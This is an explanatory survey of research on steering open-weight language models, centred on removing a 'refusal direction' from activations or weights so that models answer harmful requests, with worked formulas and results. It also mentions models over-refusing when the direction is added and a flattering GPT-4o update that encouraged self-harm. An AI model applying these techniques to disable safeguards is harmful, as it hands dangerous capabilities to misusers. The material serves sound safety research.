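# Is easy control of an open-weight AI model a safety tool or a security weakness?

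## What does it mean for a model to be easy to control, and who holds the controls?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running a long calculation on the text so far. The fixed numbers in that calculation are the model's weights. The developer sets them during training by feeding the model enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download, run and change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), "open source" is usually the wrong name for these models because most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data.

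Developers also train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A developer can strengthen or repair this behavior with modest changes to the model's internals, and someone who has downloaded the weights can remove it with much the same changes. This matters more as downloadable models improve, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

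### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes for one particular text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which arrange the calculation in a stack of layers. For every token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers that passes up through the stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this list the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

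The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms information at a single token. Both take the stream as input and add their result back to it. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer amounts to two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

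h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer starts from h″. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers below have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. So a person who adds their own vector partway up is doing what every layer does, and the layers above will process that vector like any other input.

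This is useful because researchers have found that some concepts, including refusal, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. The further the activations point along a direction, the more the concept shows in the output. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works as a control may not be the only way the model represents the concept.

### How a model comes to refuse

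A model does not learn to refuse requests from text alone, so developers train it to do so afterwards, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights toward the kind they rated well. Developers also write attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods and notes that they are meant to make a model resist misuse even where it has dangerous knowledge. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place, and the learned tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights that the developer may later publish.

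### Three ways to change behavior

Prompting, steering and fine-tuning all change what a model does, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) separates them by what they act on. Prompting changes the input, and anyone who can type to the model can do it.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, so that an activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. The weights don't change, so the original behavior returns once the addition stops. Steering requires access to the activations during the computation, which a chat window does not provide. A related method, direction removal, deletes the component of the activations along v, and someone who can edit the weights can make that deletion permanent by building it into them.

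Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so many people use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and add a small trained correction to some of the matrices (tables of numbers) that store them. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, but a correction made by multiplying a 1,000-by-10 matrix by a 10-by-1,000 matrix needs only 20,000. The saving helps an attacker as much as it helps a hospital adapt a model to its notes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts an early demonstration in which researchers used adapters to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing.

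In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under assumptions they consider practical, steering almost surely pushes a model's residual stream into internal states that no prompt can produce. They illustrated the result on three widely used models. A prompt might still produce similar text through different internal states. But showing that a model is easy to steer does not show that it is vulnerable to typed attacks, so the two need separate tests.

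### What the provider can do, and what the user can do

A person's access to a model determines which of these methods they can use. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and customers send text to it through an app or a programming interface (API). Users of an open-weight model can choose where to run it.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Any customer | Anyone who runs it |
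| Steering | The provider, and customers only if the provider offers it | Anyone who runs it |
| Fine-tuning | The provider, and customers where the provider sells a fine-tuning service | Anyone with the data and the hardware |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | The user can switch them off |
| Watching for misuse | The provider sees the traffic | No one sees all the traffic |
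| Installing a fix | The provider updates the service for everyone | Each user chooses whether to adopt it |

A hosted model's refusals are one of several defenses, since the provider can also check incoming requests, look for warning signs in the activations, read the model's intermediate reasoning and scan its answers. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. That leaves only the safeguards built into the weights, which the user can edit.

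Hosting does not make a model secure. Bengio and colleagues reported that, across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers using only prompts got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. Attackers can also use fine-tuning services. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that researchers used one to strip the protections from a closed model. Such services are still available, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GPT-5 as a model that customers could fine-tune.

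Not everyone who can download an open-weight model can run or fine-tune it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that doing so with the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they add that once one such actor has made a modified version, they can share it, and recipients can use it without the skill needed to make it.

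### One lever, two kinds of user

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes authorized steerability, which is how reliably the builder can move a model toward intended behavior, from unauthorized steerability, which is how reliably an attacker can move it toward forbidden behavior. Safety requires high authorized steerability, because a developer who cannot make a model stop or refuse has lost control of it, while security requires low unauthorized steerability. Hoscilowicz argues that the gap between the two is currently small for open-weight models, and that the only widely deployed way to widen it is to keep the weights behind an API. The paper's own experiment used only short instructions added to prompts.

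The gap between a developer's control of an open-weight model and an attacker's should be small, because both can use the same method. A developer can find the direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusal, and add a little of it to correct a model that is too compliant. An attacker who has the weights can find the same direction and subtract it. A provider can tell its engineers from its customers because customers have to use the API. There is no such checkpoint for a downloaded file, and the person editing it may be a thief, an academic auditor or a company repairing a fault that the developer never noticed.

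Correctability, a related but separate property, is how easily the developer or anyone else can fix a fault in a model after training. Someone has to devise a repair, and the repair has to reach the copies in use. Releasing a model's weights, rather than only hosting it, makes the first step easier because many more people can inspect the model and experiment with it, but it makes the second step harder. When an April 2025 update left OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month, which no one could have withdrawn in that way.

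Any change to weights or activations that weakens a model's safeguards counts as tampering, even if it is accidental. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A safeguard that survives tampering would therefore protect careless users as well as hinder malicious ones. But the same resistance might get in the way of people trying to repair the model. The central question here is whether a model can be easy to correct and still hard to subvert, and answering it depends partly on how those properties are measured.

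### Measuring whether an attack worked

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a judge. The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple search for phrases such as "I cannot help with that", and the score depends heavily on which is used. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined a claim that one jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), translating requests into Scots Gaelic, worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce the result, the model did not refuse, but its answers were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to be useful.

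Their remedy, StrongREJECT, is a set of 313 forbidden requests with an automated grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 otherwise. The other two terms grade how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. Refusals and gibberish both score zero. Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 responses and compared several automatic judges with the human verdicts. Phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT was off by about 0.01. When they ranked jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo by effectiveness, the ranking from phrase matching correlated negatively with the human one. The models in that study are now old, but StrongREJECT is still in use. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) applies it to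 attacks that range from prompts to edited weights.

The third measure is utility, a model's ability on ordinary tasks. It is usually measured with a benchmark such as MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the multiple-choice test MMLU. Utility matters because an attack that overcomes a model's refusals can also make the model less capable. To isolate this effect, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless MMLU questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's score the most.

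Attack success rate and graded score can rank the same attacks differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro and we test two attacks on it, each with 100 harmful requests. After attack A, the model answers 95 requests, but the edit has damaged it so badly that its answers average 0.1 for quality and its MMLU-Pro score falls to 15%. After attack B, it answers only 60, but their average quality is 0.8 and its MMLU-Pro score is 69%. A has the higher success rate, but its graded score (success rate times average quality) is 0.095, while B's is 0.48, about five times as high. A defender who looked only at success rate would worry more about A, even though B leaves the model better able to help with harmful requests.

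### Complying, being capable, and having bad aims

Souly and colleagues chose StrongREJECT requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm. Even a perfect score therefore shows that a model complied competently, but not that it could help anyone do something they could not have managed with a search engine.

Discussions of tampering sometimes confuse two goals, making a model comply and making it capable of harm. Making a model comply means removing its refusals. The result is limited by what the model already knows, so a model that never learned virology will still be bad at it. Making a model capable of harm means giving it knowledge or skills it lacked, typically by fine-tuning it on specialist material, and the test is how well it performs on hard tasks in the dangerous field. An attack can do well at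 one of these goals and poorly at the other.

Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with harmful requests. Making it pursue bad aims is a different change, which leads it to give harmful answers to harmless requests. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. "Aims" is a loose word for this, and Hoscilowicz recommends treating such terms as labels for patterns in a model's output, without inferring an intention behind them. The attack success rate is poorly suited to detecting this pattern because it counts only answers to harmful requests.

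## How can one direction inside a model turn refusal on or off?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) stopped 13 open-weight chat models from refusing harmful requests by deleting one direction from each model's activations. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. The method needed no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and they estimated that the computing would cost under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The earlier fine-tuning attack on Llama 2-Chat 70B cost under $200 and needed a collection of harmful answers to train on.

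The 13 models date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since questioned whether refusal depends on only one direction and whether it is as easy to remove from newer models, but much of that work starts from the same method.

### The idea before 2024

Most of the necessary techniques had been published by the end of 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes activation addition, a method that needs only a single pair of prompts and no training. In one example, the researchers ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model continued a different text. The model then completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share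 of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because the two never differ only in the property of interest. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore averaged the difference over many pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question answered two ways, one showing the behavior and the other its opposite. For refusal, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Adding the vector raised that to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56, which made refusal less likely but did not turn it off. The 2024 paper, which Panickssery co-wrote, describes the earlier vector as effective on multiple-choice questions but not on long written answers.

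In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) described both operations used in the 2024 experiment, adding a vector and projecting one out. They also explained that finding a direction that predicts a concept shows only a correlation. To show that the model depends on the direction, researchers have to change it and see the behavior change, or remove it and see the behavior fail.

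Their results on Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model, show why the distinction matters. They found a direction that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy. It stayed that accurate when they appended an adversarial suffix, a nonsensical string that cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests to 16%. The direction therefore evidently did not determine whether the model would refuse.

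### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for a Memorial Day speech. They ran each instruction through the model and recorded the residual stream after the model had processed the whole instruction but before it began its answer. They then used the difference-in-means method, averaging the recordings for each set and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one.

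Suppose a toy model's stream holds only three numbers, and the harmful average is (4, 5, 1) while the harmless average is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4, 0). The third number is the same in both averages, so it cancels, as would anything else the two groups share, such as being in English or being an instruction. Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points the same way but has length one. This unit vector is the candidate refusal direction.

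A real model yields many candidate directions because the averages differ across layers and tokens. The researchers picked one per model by trying each candidate on a separate small set of instructions. They wanted a direction that stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added, while barely changing the model's response to harmless requests. They ran the final tests on instructions that appeared in neither set, because success on the instructions used to choose the direction would have proved little.

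They also ruled out directions from the last layers, close to where the model picks its next word, because deleting one of those might only have stopped the model from producing the words that usually open a refusal. As a check, they asked an edited Llama 3 8B to repeat a stock refusal sentence, and it did. The edit had removed the model's tendency to refuse but not its ability to write the words.

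### Adding it and removing it

Addition is the steering operation described earlier, with the refusal direction as the vector:

h′ = h + αr

Removal first measures how far the activation h points along r, then subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

Multiplying the matching entries of h and r and adding the results gives the dot product h·r. Because r has length one, h·r is the size of h's component along r.

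If h = (2, 1, 2) and r is the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from above, then h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2. Removing the direction means subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product of this vector with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing along r remains. The third number has not changed because r's third number is 0. Adding the direction to h with α = 3 instead gives (3.8, 3.4, 2), and the component along r rises from 2 to 5.

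An attacker could also weaken refusal by subtracting a fixed amount of r, which is addition with a negative α. In the toy model, the harmful average has a component of 6.4 along r and the harmless average has 1.4. Subtracting the full difference of 5 lowers the harmful average to 1.4, the usual level for harmless requests, but it also lowers the harmless average to −3.6, a value that may never have occurred in training. Removal sets both to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a major limitation of adding a fixed vector, which is that the size of the change doesn't depend on how much of the behavior is already present.

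The researchers added the direction at a single layer and let the later layers process it. They removed it at every layer because a later layer could otherwise write it back into the stream.

### Making the removal permanent

Removing the direction while the model runs means inserting an extra step wherever a layer writes to the stream. Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. Suppose that a matrix W turns some internal vector t into an output Wt, which the layer then adds to the stream. The edit replaces W with

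W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

where rᵀW is a row of numbers giving the component of each column of W along r. The edited matrix then outputs Wt − (r·Wt)r, which is the removal formula applied to the layer's contribution before it reaches the stream. If the original matrix would have written (2, 1, 2), the edited one writes (0.8, −0.6, 2).

This works because the stream is a sum, and if none of its parts has a component along r, the total can't have one either. Making the same edit to everything that writes to the stream therefore prevents the model from representing r there.

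The edited matrices are the same size as the originals, so the model runs at the same speed and needs no special software. The change is saved in the weights file, so anyone who receives a copy gets a model that no longer refuses, even if they don't know how it was made. Mathematicians call the correction to each matrix "rank one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the correction takes 2,000 numbers, a tenth of what the low-rank adapter described earlier needs.

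### The test on 13 models

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful instructions from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench, covering subjects such as fraud, malware and physical harm. They computed two scores. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a Meta model built to detect harmful text, classified as safe.

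The unedited models refused nearly all the harmful instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models and led them to give harmful answers. When the researchers added the direction while running 100 harmless instructions, models that had answered almost all of them began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

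For Llama 3 8B, the researchers compared removing the direction with two other ways of disabling refusal: subtracting the harmful-minus-harmless difference, and fine-tuning on 243 harmful requests with harmful answers. The last column below measures how poorly each version predicts the unedited model's own answers to harmless requests, so a low number means little else has changed.

| Llama 3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score | Prediction loss on harmless answers |
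|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.195 |
| Direction removed | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.213 |
| Difference subtracted | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.273 |

All three methods nearly eliminated refusals. Removal changed the model's ordinary behavior least, while subtraction more than doubled the loss, as expected from the toy example. Fine-tuning produced slightly more harmful answers, but the researchers first had to build the set of harmful examples, which they describe as the laborious part.

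A safety score of 0.15 after removal can include safe answers that aren't refusals, so it doesn't mean that the model still refused 15% of the time. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that it is round, which counts as both compliant and safe. The phrase count can also label a harmful answer as a refusal. An edited Qwen 72B opened one answer with a standard refusal and then outlined how to break into a laboratory.

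On the 159 requests in a second benchmark, HarmBench, the attack success rate after the weight edit was 84% for Qwen 14B but only 23% for Llama 2 7B and 4% for Llama 2 70B. The difference came largely from the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. Llama 2's default prompt includes long instructions to avoid harmful content. Without it, the success rate was 80% for the 7B model and 63% for the 70B model. An attacker who runs their own copy can leave the prompt out, so the higher figures better reflect the risk.

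Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal, but an edited Llama 2 70B with safety instructions in its prompt gave a successful harmful answer to only one request in 23. The model seems to have another way of refusing that the edit did not remove. The wording of the prompt does not fully explain the low rate, because giving the Llama 2 prompt to an edited Qwen 7B lowered its attack success rate only from 79% to 76%.

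The edit barely reduced the models' capabilities. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Excluding TruthfulQA, the average loss across models and benchmarks was under one percentage point. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, falling from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K. Removing the direction mostly avoids the loss of capability that many jailbreak prompts cause, so it is more useful to an attacker than its success rate alone suggests.

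Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, did fall for all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. The researchers note that the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models learn to refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons for a cover-up. Whatever the direction represents, it seems to help models resist false premises as well as decline harmful requests.

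### Why a single direction can have this effect

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Neural networks don't have to work this way. Refusal could have depended on a different complex combination of numbers for each kind of request, in which case no single deletion would have removed it.

The idea goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language programs used to represent words. Researchers noticed in 2013 that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", suggesting that gender corresponded to a consistent direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are.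 The strong form is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak form has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a failed case isn't one of the concepts it covers.

Lee and colleagues recommend testing one concept at a time, in a named model, at a named place inside it and on a stated set of inputs. A small model that learned the board game Othello shows how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers tried to read the color of each piece from the model's activations with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, and got 62–75% right. The same kind of probe got 99% right when they used it to read whether each piece was "mine" or "yours" for the player to move, which showed that the model did hold the information in linear form.

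The refusal experiment provides stronger evidence than a probe because the researchers changed the direction and saw the behavior change. However, it covers only refusal in 13 models and does not show that other behaviors work the same way.

Researchers only partly understand why training produces directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified mathematical model of text, that learning to predict the next token leads a network of any architecture to represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues object that proofs of this kind cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of the network. They regard this mismatch as an open problem. Directions may also form because later layers can read them with little computation, but Lee and colleagues call that explanation largely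 speculative.

More is known about what happens after someone adds the vector. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) applied the difference-in-means method to three small models. Subtracting the vector made the models answer 80–85% of harmful requests, and adding it made them answer at most 3% of harmless ones. The researchers then blocked possible routes for the effect one at a time. Attention chooses which tokens to draw on and passes information from them. When they froze the choice of tokens at its unsteered values, steering lost only about 9 percentage points of its effectiveness. When they froze the information passed along, it lost 64. The vector therefore works mainly by changing the information that attention passes along, and hardly at all by changing which tokens it draws on.

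Adding an adversarial suffix to a prompt seems to suppress the refusal direction without any edit to the weights. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that a nonsensical suffix drew attention away from the harmful part of the request and toward itself. The component along the refusal direction then fell close to its level for harmless requests, and the model complied. They tested one suffix in one small model, so this is only weak evidence that typed attacks and weight edits can act on the same internal quantity.

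It also seems to conflict with the Vicuna result, in which the harmfulness direction kept its accuracy under a similar attack. The simplest explanation is that the two groups found different directions, one closer to recognizing harm and the other closer to acting on that recognition. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a label for what their direction does, and don't claim to know what it means. They allow that it may represent harm, danger or something without a simple name.

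### The knowledge stays in the model

The edit contains very little information, since it consists of one direction computed from requests without their answers. An edited model that writes a detailed phishing email must therefore be using what it learned before the edit. Refusal training had suppressed the behavior without removing the knowledge behind it.

The yoga example shows the same thing in reverse. Gemma 7B still knew about yoga when the researchers added the direction, and it could list the benefits again as soon as they stopped. An edited Llama 3 8B could also still describe a policy it no longer followed. When given five requests and asked which it should reject, it picked the same three as the unedited model, though its reasons were muddled.

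Part of the mechanism behind refusal also appears to predate safety training. Arditi and colleagues examined the base versions of four chat models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. A base model only continues text and does not refuse anything. Yet its activations pointed strongly along the chat model's refusal direction for harmful requests and weakly for harmless ones, much as the chat model's did. The researchers concluded that safety training had probably connected a distinction the model already made to a new response, rather than building the direction from scratch. If so, it is less surprising that one small edit can break the connection.

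Turning off refusal gives an attacker access only to capabilities the model already has. An edited Gemma 7B complied with a request for a bomb-making tutorial but was not capable of giving a harmful one. It confidently described a mixture of ordinary household ingredients, which Llama Guard 2 judged safe. The same edit to a model with expertise in weapons would expose that expertise.

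## Is refusal really one direction, and do newer models resist its removal?

The 2024 experiment showed that deleting one direction is enough to stop a chat model from refusing. Later work has found other directions with the same effect, which the experiment had not ruled out. The 13 models it tested answered straight away, whereas many current open-weight models write out their reasoning first. This leaves open how many directions refusal involves and whether removing one still works on recent models.

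### Several directions have the same effect

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by averaging activations. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradient descent, the method developers use to train models. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

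In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing these directions suppressed refusal about as well as removing the averaged ones and did less damage. Scores on TruthfulQA, which had fallen for all 13 earlier models, fell about 40% less on average. Removing the averaged direction from Qwen2.5 14B lowered its score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the new one lowered it only to 67.9. Some of the damage seen in 2024 therefore probably came from an imprecise estimate of the direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

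Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions of refusal directions. If two perpendicular directions each control refusal, and every mixture of them with positive weights does too, the mixtures fill a wedge, or two-dimensional cone, containing infinitely many refusal directions. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. When they drew 256 directions from each cone, the least effective ones controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this decline was smaller in larger models, perhaps because their wider residual streams have room for more separate directions.

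Two perpendicular directions may still be part of the same mechanism. Removing one doesn't change the component along the other at that point in the residual stream, but later layers may compute the second from the first. The researchers saw this happen, so they set a stricter test in which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, however, removing four or more together worked better than removing the averaged direction.

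The researchers used the averaged direction to generate a set of answers and refusals, then trained every direction in the search toward that same set. The search may therefore have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

### Why one direction can still be enough

Many directions can affect refusal even if the model makes a single decision about whether to refuse. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the first two numbers in its stream add up to 4 or more. A harmful request gives (3, 3) and a harmless one gives (1, 1). Setting the first number to 0 for the harmful request leaves (0, 3), a sum of 3, so the model complies. Setting the second number to 0 has the same effect, and adding 3 to either number makes the model refuse the harmless request. The two numbers lie along perpendicular directions, but either direction controls refusal because a later step uses only the sum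 of the numbers.

Real models behave somewhat like this when researchers add a direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 directions in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a different set of requests for each direction. Some sets contained harmful requests, while others contained requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as human. In Gemma 2 9B, typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs were close to 0.

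Despite these differences, adding almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect. The researchers used 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of each set, whichever direction they added. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed how often Qwen 7B refused.

The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. A direction computed from requests that treated the model as human led it to stress that it was not human, while a safety direction led it to mention harm or illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for directions tied to missing knowledge and to safety. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, though the size of the increase varied widely between model families. In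 one matched example, the stated reason for refusing changed with the direction.

Joad and colleagues traced the common effect to shared components with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many simpler features, only a few of them active at once. The 11 directions were different mixtures of a common core of refusal features, with additional features for particular styles or subjects.

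Their removal results are less consistent. On harmful requests that the models normally refused, removing the general safety direction stopped only 2–14% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 70–87%. In a separate test, removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left the models refusing roughly 30–50% of incomplete or unsupported requests. The two results for safety refusals are hard to reconcile. Still, the mixed-direction result shows that removing one direction can stop most refusals if it is computed from varied enough examples.

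Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured control directly in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behavior. Each extra direction should improve control up to that number and add little beyond it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a success only if the answer was also coherent.

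For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough to cause or suppress refusal. Three ways of computing the direction all worked on Qwen, and two of them worked on Llama. This fits the finding that several directions are interchangeable.

Refusals were harder to suppress when the models had been instructed to refuse. The researchers told them to refuse everything, including a question about how nuclear fission differs from fusion, and removing even five directions did not reliably suppress these refusals. Removal had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. However, as with Llama 2's safety prompt, whoever runs the model can leave the instruction out.

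The two sides of the dispute are therefore mostly measuring different things. A model can represent refusal along many directions even when one is enough to control it, and an attacker needs only one that works. In 2024, removing one direction worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues tested whether further directions add control in only two small models, and Wollschläger and colleagues found signs that refusal has more dimensions in larger ones.

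### Why refusal training may leave so few dimensions

Harmful requests vary widely, yet refusing them depends on only a few directions. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) suggests that this is because the refusals used in training are too uniform. Developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and many of those refusals open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".

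In training, each example pushes the model's activations toward making the desired next token more likely. At the last layer, the push for the first token of a refusal is

w − (average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions)

where w is the vector the model uses to score the desired token. If every refusal starts with the same token, w is the same in every push. Requests about fraud, malware and weapons then all move the activations in much the same direction.

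Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank. Take a table M with one row per harmful request, where each row records how far that request's activations lie from the harmless average. Its stable rank is

sr(M) = (sum of the squares of all entries) / (largest share of that sum along any one direction)

The squared entries of the rows (3, 0) and (3, 0) total 18, all of it along one direction, so the stable rank is 18/18 = 1. Rows of (3, 0) and (0, 3) also total 18, but no direction accounts for more than 9, so the stable rank is 2. Rows of (3, 0) and (0, 1) give 10/9, or about 1.1. The ordinary rank in that last case is 2, but the stable rank is close to 1 because the second direction contributes little to the total.

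Stable rank also applies to the opening tokens of refusals in the training data. Labunets proved that it equals 1/f, where f is the fraction of refusals that start with the most common opening. It is 1 when every refusal starts the same way and 4 when refusals are split equally among four openings. If 70% start the same way, it is about 1.4, however varied the other 30% are.

In OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, the activations for 60 harmful requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. To test whether varied openings would raise it, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the time, to keep the versions comparable. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and removing a single direction reduced refusals by less.

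Base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and checkpoints from different stages of OLMo's training support the view that safety training connects this distinction to refusal. The direction Labunets computed in the OLMo base model had almost no effect on refusal, because that model hardly refused anything. Removing a direction began to reduce refusals once the model had trained on example answers, and the effect grew in later stages.

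Labunets tested one model with a billion parameters and did not try removing several directions at once, the natural next step for an attacker facing a higher stable rank. Labunets also writes that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defense. Researchers have also developed training methods aimed more directly at preventing the removal of refusal.

### What reasoning changes

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, text that works through the request, before it answers. This text becomes part of the input for the answer, so it offers a second way for refusal to survive a change to the activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the text from that of the activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful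 requests, all of which it normally refused.

| Steering while the model answers | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39–43% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Reused from the steered run | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering failed more than half the time. Removing that reasoning raised compliance to 70%, so the reasoning had evidently been reinforcing the refusal. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, it complied almost every time. Without steering, that new reasoning still led the model to answer about half the requests.

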